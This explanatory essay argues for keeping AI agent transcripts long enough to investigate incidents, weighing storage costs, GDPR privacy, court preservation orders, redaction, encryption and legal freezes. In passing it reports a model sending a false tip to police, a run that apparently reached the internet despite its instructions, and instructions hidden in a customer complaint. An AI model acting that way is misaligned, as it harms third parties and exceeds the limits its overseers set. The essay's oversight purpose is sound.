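In the police case, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. Police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). If transcripts had been kept for only 30 days, Anthropic could have learned about the tip from the police but would have had no transcript to explain why the model sent it.

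All records of the January incident would have been lost. Even the AI Act's six-month minimum would have been too short, because the records could have been deleted by the end of July.

The investigation itself also takes time. OpenAI's security staff noticed unusual activity within days, but under a 30-day limit all the main transcripts would have been deleted before METR finished its work. Anthropic has since agreed to an investigation by METR that will last at least eight weeks and include transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, which investigators want so they can find out whether the behavior was new. Anthropic also published the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident so that others could build on its analysis, which it couldn't have done if it had kept only a summary.

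These delays probably understate how long incidents can stay hidden. People found the January incident because its transcript still existed seven months later. If a similar run had happened at a company that deletes transcripts after 30 days, people might never have learned of it, in which case it would not appear in the table.

### What it costs to store a run

Suppose an agent run has 40 steps and its context grows by 2,000 tokens at each step. The context holds 2,000 tokens at step 1, 4,000 at step 2 and 80,000 at step 40. A journal that saves the full context at every step stores:

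2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 40) = 2,000 × 820 = 1,640,000 tokens

Most of that is repetition, since the first 2,000 tokens appear 40 times. A journal that saves only what each step adds stores 40 × 2,000 = 80,000 tokens, about a twentieth as much, and software can rebuild the context at any step by joining the additions up to that point.

A token of English text takes about four bytes, so the shorter version is about 320 kilobytes. A company with 10,000 such runs a day would collect 576 gigabytes in 180 days. At $20 per terabyte per month, storing that would cost about $12 a month, or about $236 if the company saved every full context. If all 481 million transcripts in Anthropic's wider search were 320 kilobytes each, storing them would cost about $3,100 a month. Cost is therefore a poor reason to delete text early, although screenshots, video and copies of an agent's disk can take far more space.

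Joining the additions no longer reproduces the model's context once the harness has compacted it. If the harness replaces 40,000 tokens of messages with a 3,000-token summary after step 20, the context at step 21 might be 5,000 tokens, but joining all the additions would produce 42,000. The journal therefore needs a new checkpoint, a full copy of the context just after compaction, to which software can join later additions.

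After compaction replaces earlier messages with a summary, the replay software needs a checkpoint to reconstruct the context correctly, whereas a database checkpoint mostly saves time. A model probably wrote the summary and might write a different one if run again. The checkpoint adds 3,000 tokens to the 80,000 already in the journal. Deleting the earlier messages would save half the space, but the investigator could no longer see what the summary left out.

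Weights are larger but need storing only once per version. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes two terabytes, which costs $40 a month at the same price per terabyte. Theft is a stronger reason than cost to worry about keeping old weights, since each extra copy could be stolen.

### The case against keeping everything

The strongest objections concern privacy. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need (data minimisation) and to keep it no longer than necessary. People can often have their data erased, though a company may refuse if it has a legal duty to keep the data or needs it for a legal claim. An agent's journal is hard to reconcile with these rules because it records whatever enters the context. A customer who complains about a kettle may mention an illness, and an agent with access to email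 will read messages from people who have never heard of the company.

datenschutz notizen's *AI Logging Under the EU AI Act* describes the Act's six months as a legal baseline for deciding how long to keep logs. That gives a company with a high-risk system a reason to keep the required events for that long. It is a weaker reason to keep every word of every conversation, and no reason at all for a company outside the logging rules. Such a company would need to justify its journal by the harm that its agent could do.

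A full journal is also valuable to thieves, because a complete transcript of a break-in could contain working passwords and instructions for the attack. Deleting each journal after 30 days limits how much an intruder can steal at once.

A lawsuit can also require a developer to keep data longer than it planned. In a copyright case brought by The New York Times and other publishers, Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI on 13 May 2025 to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered conversations that users had deleted, because the publishers argued that these might contain evidence of copying. It did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise or business customers with zero-retention contracts. OpenAI objected that the order broke its privacy promises to people who had nothing to do with the case.

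The two sides later agreed to end the general duty, which stopped on 26 September 2025 after about four and a half months. The judge approved the agreement on 9 October. OpenAI went back to its normal deletion schedule for new conversations, but it had to keep what it had already preserved. The court separately ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million conversations with identifying details removed.

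US courts have ordered companies to produce prompts, outputs and testing documents in other cases too, according to RadarFirst's *Special Considerations Causality and Severity* (2026), though some have protected material prepared for litigation. RadarFirst advises incident teams that use AI in their analysis to limit how long they retain it. A lawyer may therefore want to delete records that an investigator would want to read. This objection to keeping records is the least persuasive, because it treats evidence against the company as a drawback, although customers also lose privacy when a court obtains their conversations.

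### Ways to protect the records

Developers can reduce these risks without deleting everything, but each method takes something from the investigator.

Redaction removes personal details and keeps the rest. Suppose the shop's software replaces order numbers with the word ORDER, because they can identify customers. The complaint becomes "The kettle from ORDER arrived cracked", and the database reply becomes "ORDER 48.00 1 KETTLE". The refund is still recorded as 4821.00. An investigator can see that the amount is wrong, but not that the agent used the order number as the refund amount. Resampling wouldn't reproduce the error either, because the redacted text has no order number to copy. The shop loses less evidence if it keeps the exact text for a few months before redacting it.

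The shop can erase a customer's data without altering the log's text if it encrypts each customer's records with a separate key and deletes that key when the customer asks for erasure. Every copy of the records becomes unreadable, including those in old backups. If the shop's hash chain covers the encrypted text, the chain still passes verification, so the erasure doesn't look like tampering.

The drawback is that erasure is complete, so an attacker who had hidden instructions in a complaint could destroy the evidence by requesting erasure, unless the shop noticed the attack in time to refuse. Some records also contain several people's data. If an email thread is encrypted under one person's key, deleting that key makes everyone else's messages unreadable too.

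Restricting access takes the least evidence away from an investigator. A company can keep the full journal but require two people to approve each search and record who looked at what. This slows the investigation, and outsiders may still depend on the company to choose what they see, as METR did at OpenAI. It also protects less than the other methods, because someone could still steal the complete text or a court could demand it.

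Keeping only hashes protects the text best and costs the investigator most, because a hash can confirm a text but cannot reveal it.

Short, predictable values are an exception. There are only a million possible refunds up to $10,000, counting in cents, so anyone with the hash, including a thief, could hash them all in about a second and find the one that matches. To prevent this, developers mix a secret random value into the text before hashing it, and nobody can then check the hash without that value.

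### Short limits, longer limits and freezes

The simplest design is to keep the journal of every run for the same short period. This is easy to explain to customers, and nobody has to judge which runs matter, but the period has to be longer than the longest delay between a run and its review. If the shop reviews each month's refunds on the fifth of the next month, it will find a mistaken refund of 1 March on 5 April, 35 days later. If it keeps journals for only 30 days, it will already have deleted the one for that refund. Keeping them for 90 days would leave almost two months to investigate.

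A second design keeps records of some runs for longer, such as those with payment tools or internet access. This limits the extra loss of privacy to the runs that could do the most harm. But it depends on somebody sorting the runs correctly before anything goes wrong. According to its instructions, the model in the January run had no internet access, so a rule that relied on those instructions would have wrongly assigned the run to the shorter retention period.

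Sorting by what happened is safer. If Anthropic had decided what to keep by using its first-stage scan, which looked for signs of internet access, it could have discarded 98 percent of the transcripts and still had the evidence of all four known incidents. That is promising, but the company already knew what it was looking for, and such a scan would tend to miss other kinds of incidents.

Keeping a random sample of the remaining runs would help with problems that nobody anticipated, provided they recur. If a fault affects 500 runs, a 1 percent sample will include about five of them, but the sample has only a 1 percent chance of including an incident that happens once.

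The third design is a freeze, which lawyers call a legal hold. It suspends deletion as soon as somebody suspects an incident. A freeze would have saved the OpenAI transcripts, because the company noticed the problem within days. It could not have saved the January transcript, because nobody suspected anything for seven months, so a freeze must be combined with one of the other designs. Of the three, longer retention for runs that affected the outside world would have made the most difference in 2026. Keeping those runs for a year would have covered every incident in the table and left time to investigate.

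A freeze should cover the exact model weights, harness and tool definitions in use at the time, as well as the logs. Without the weights, nobody can resample the decision, and without the harness and tool definitions, playback may test the wrong software. The January incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, so keeping only the released model would not have let investigators rerun it. Developers should also specify who may run the stored model, or investigators could lack access to it, as METR did at OpenAI.

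None of this has to delay a repair. The shop can save a copy of the faulty refund tool and then replace the tool the same afternoon. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* describes the EU's rule as a ban on changes that could affect the analysis unless the authorities know about the changes, so a company with a high-risk system would also have to notify the authorities.

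The freeze also has to cover the records that other companies hold, since the model provider may delete its copy after 30 days. If the shop writes to the provider and the payment company on the day it finds the missing $4,773, it can give them the order, the time and the payment reference, so neither has to preserve much. The court order against OpenAI covered the conversations of a vast number of people because the publishers could not say in advance which ones mattered.
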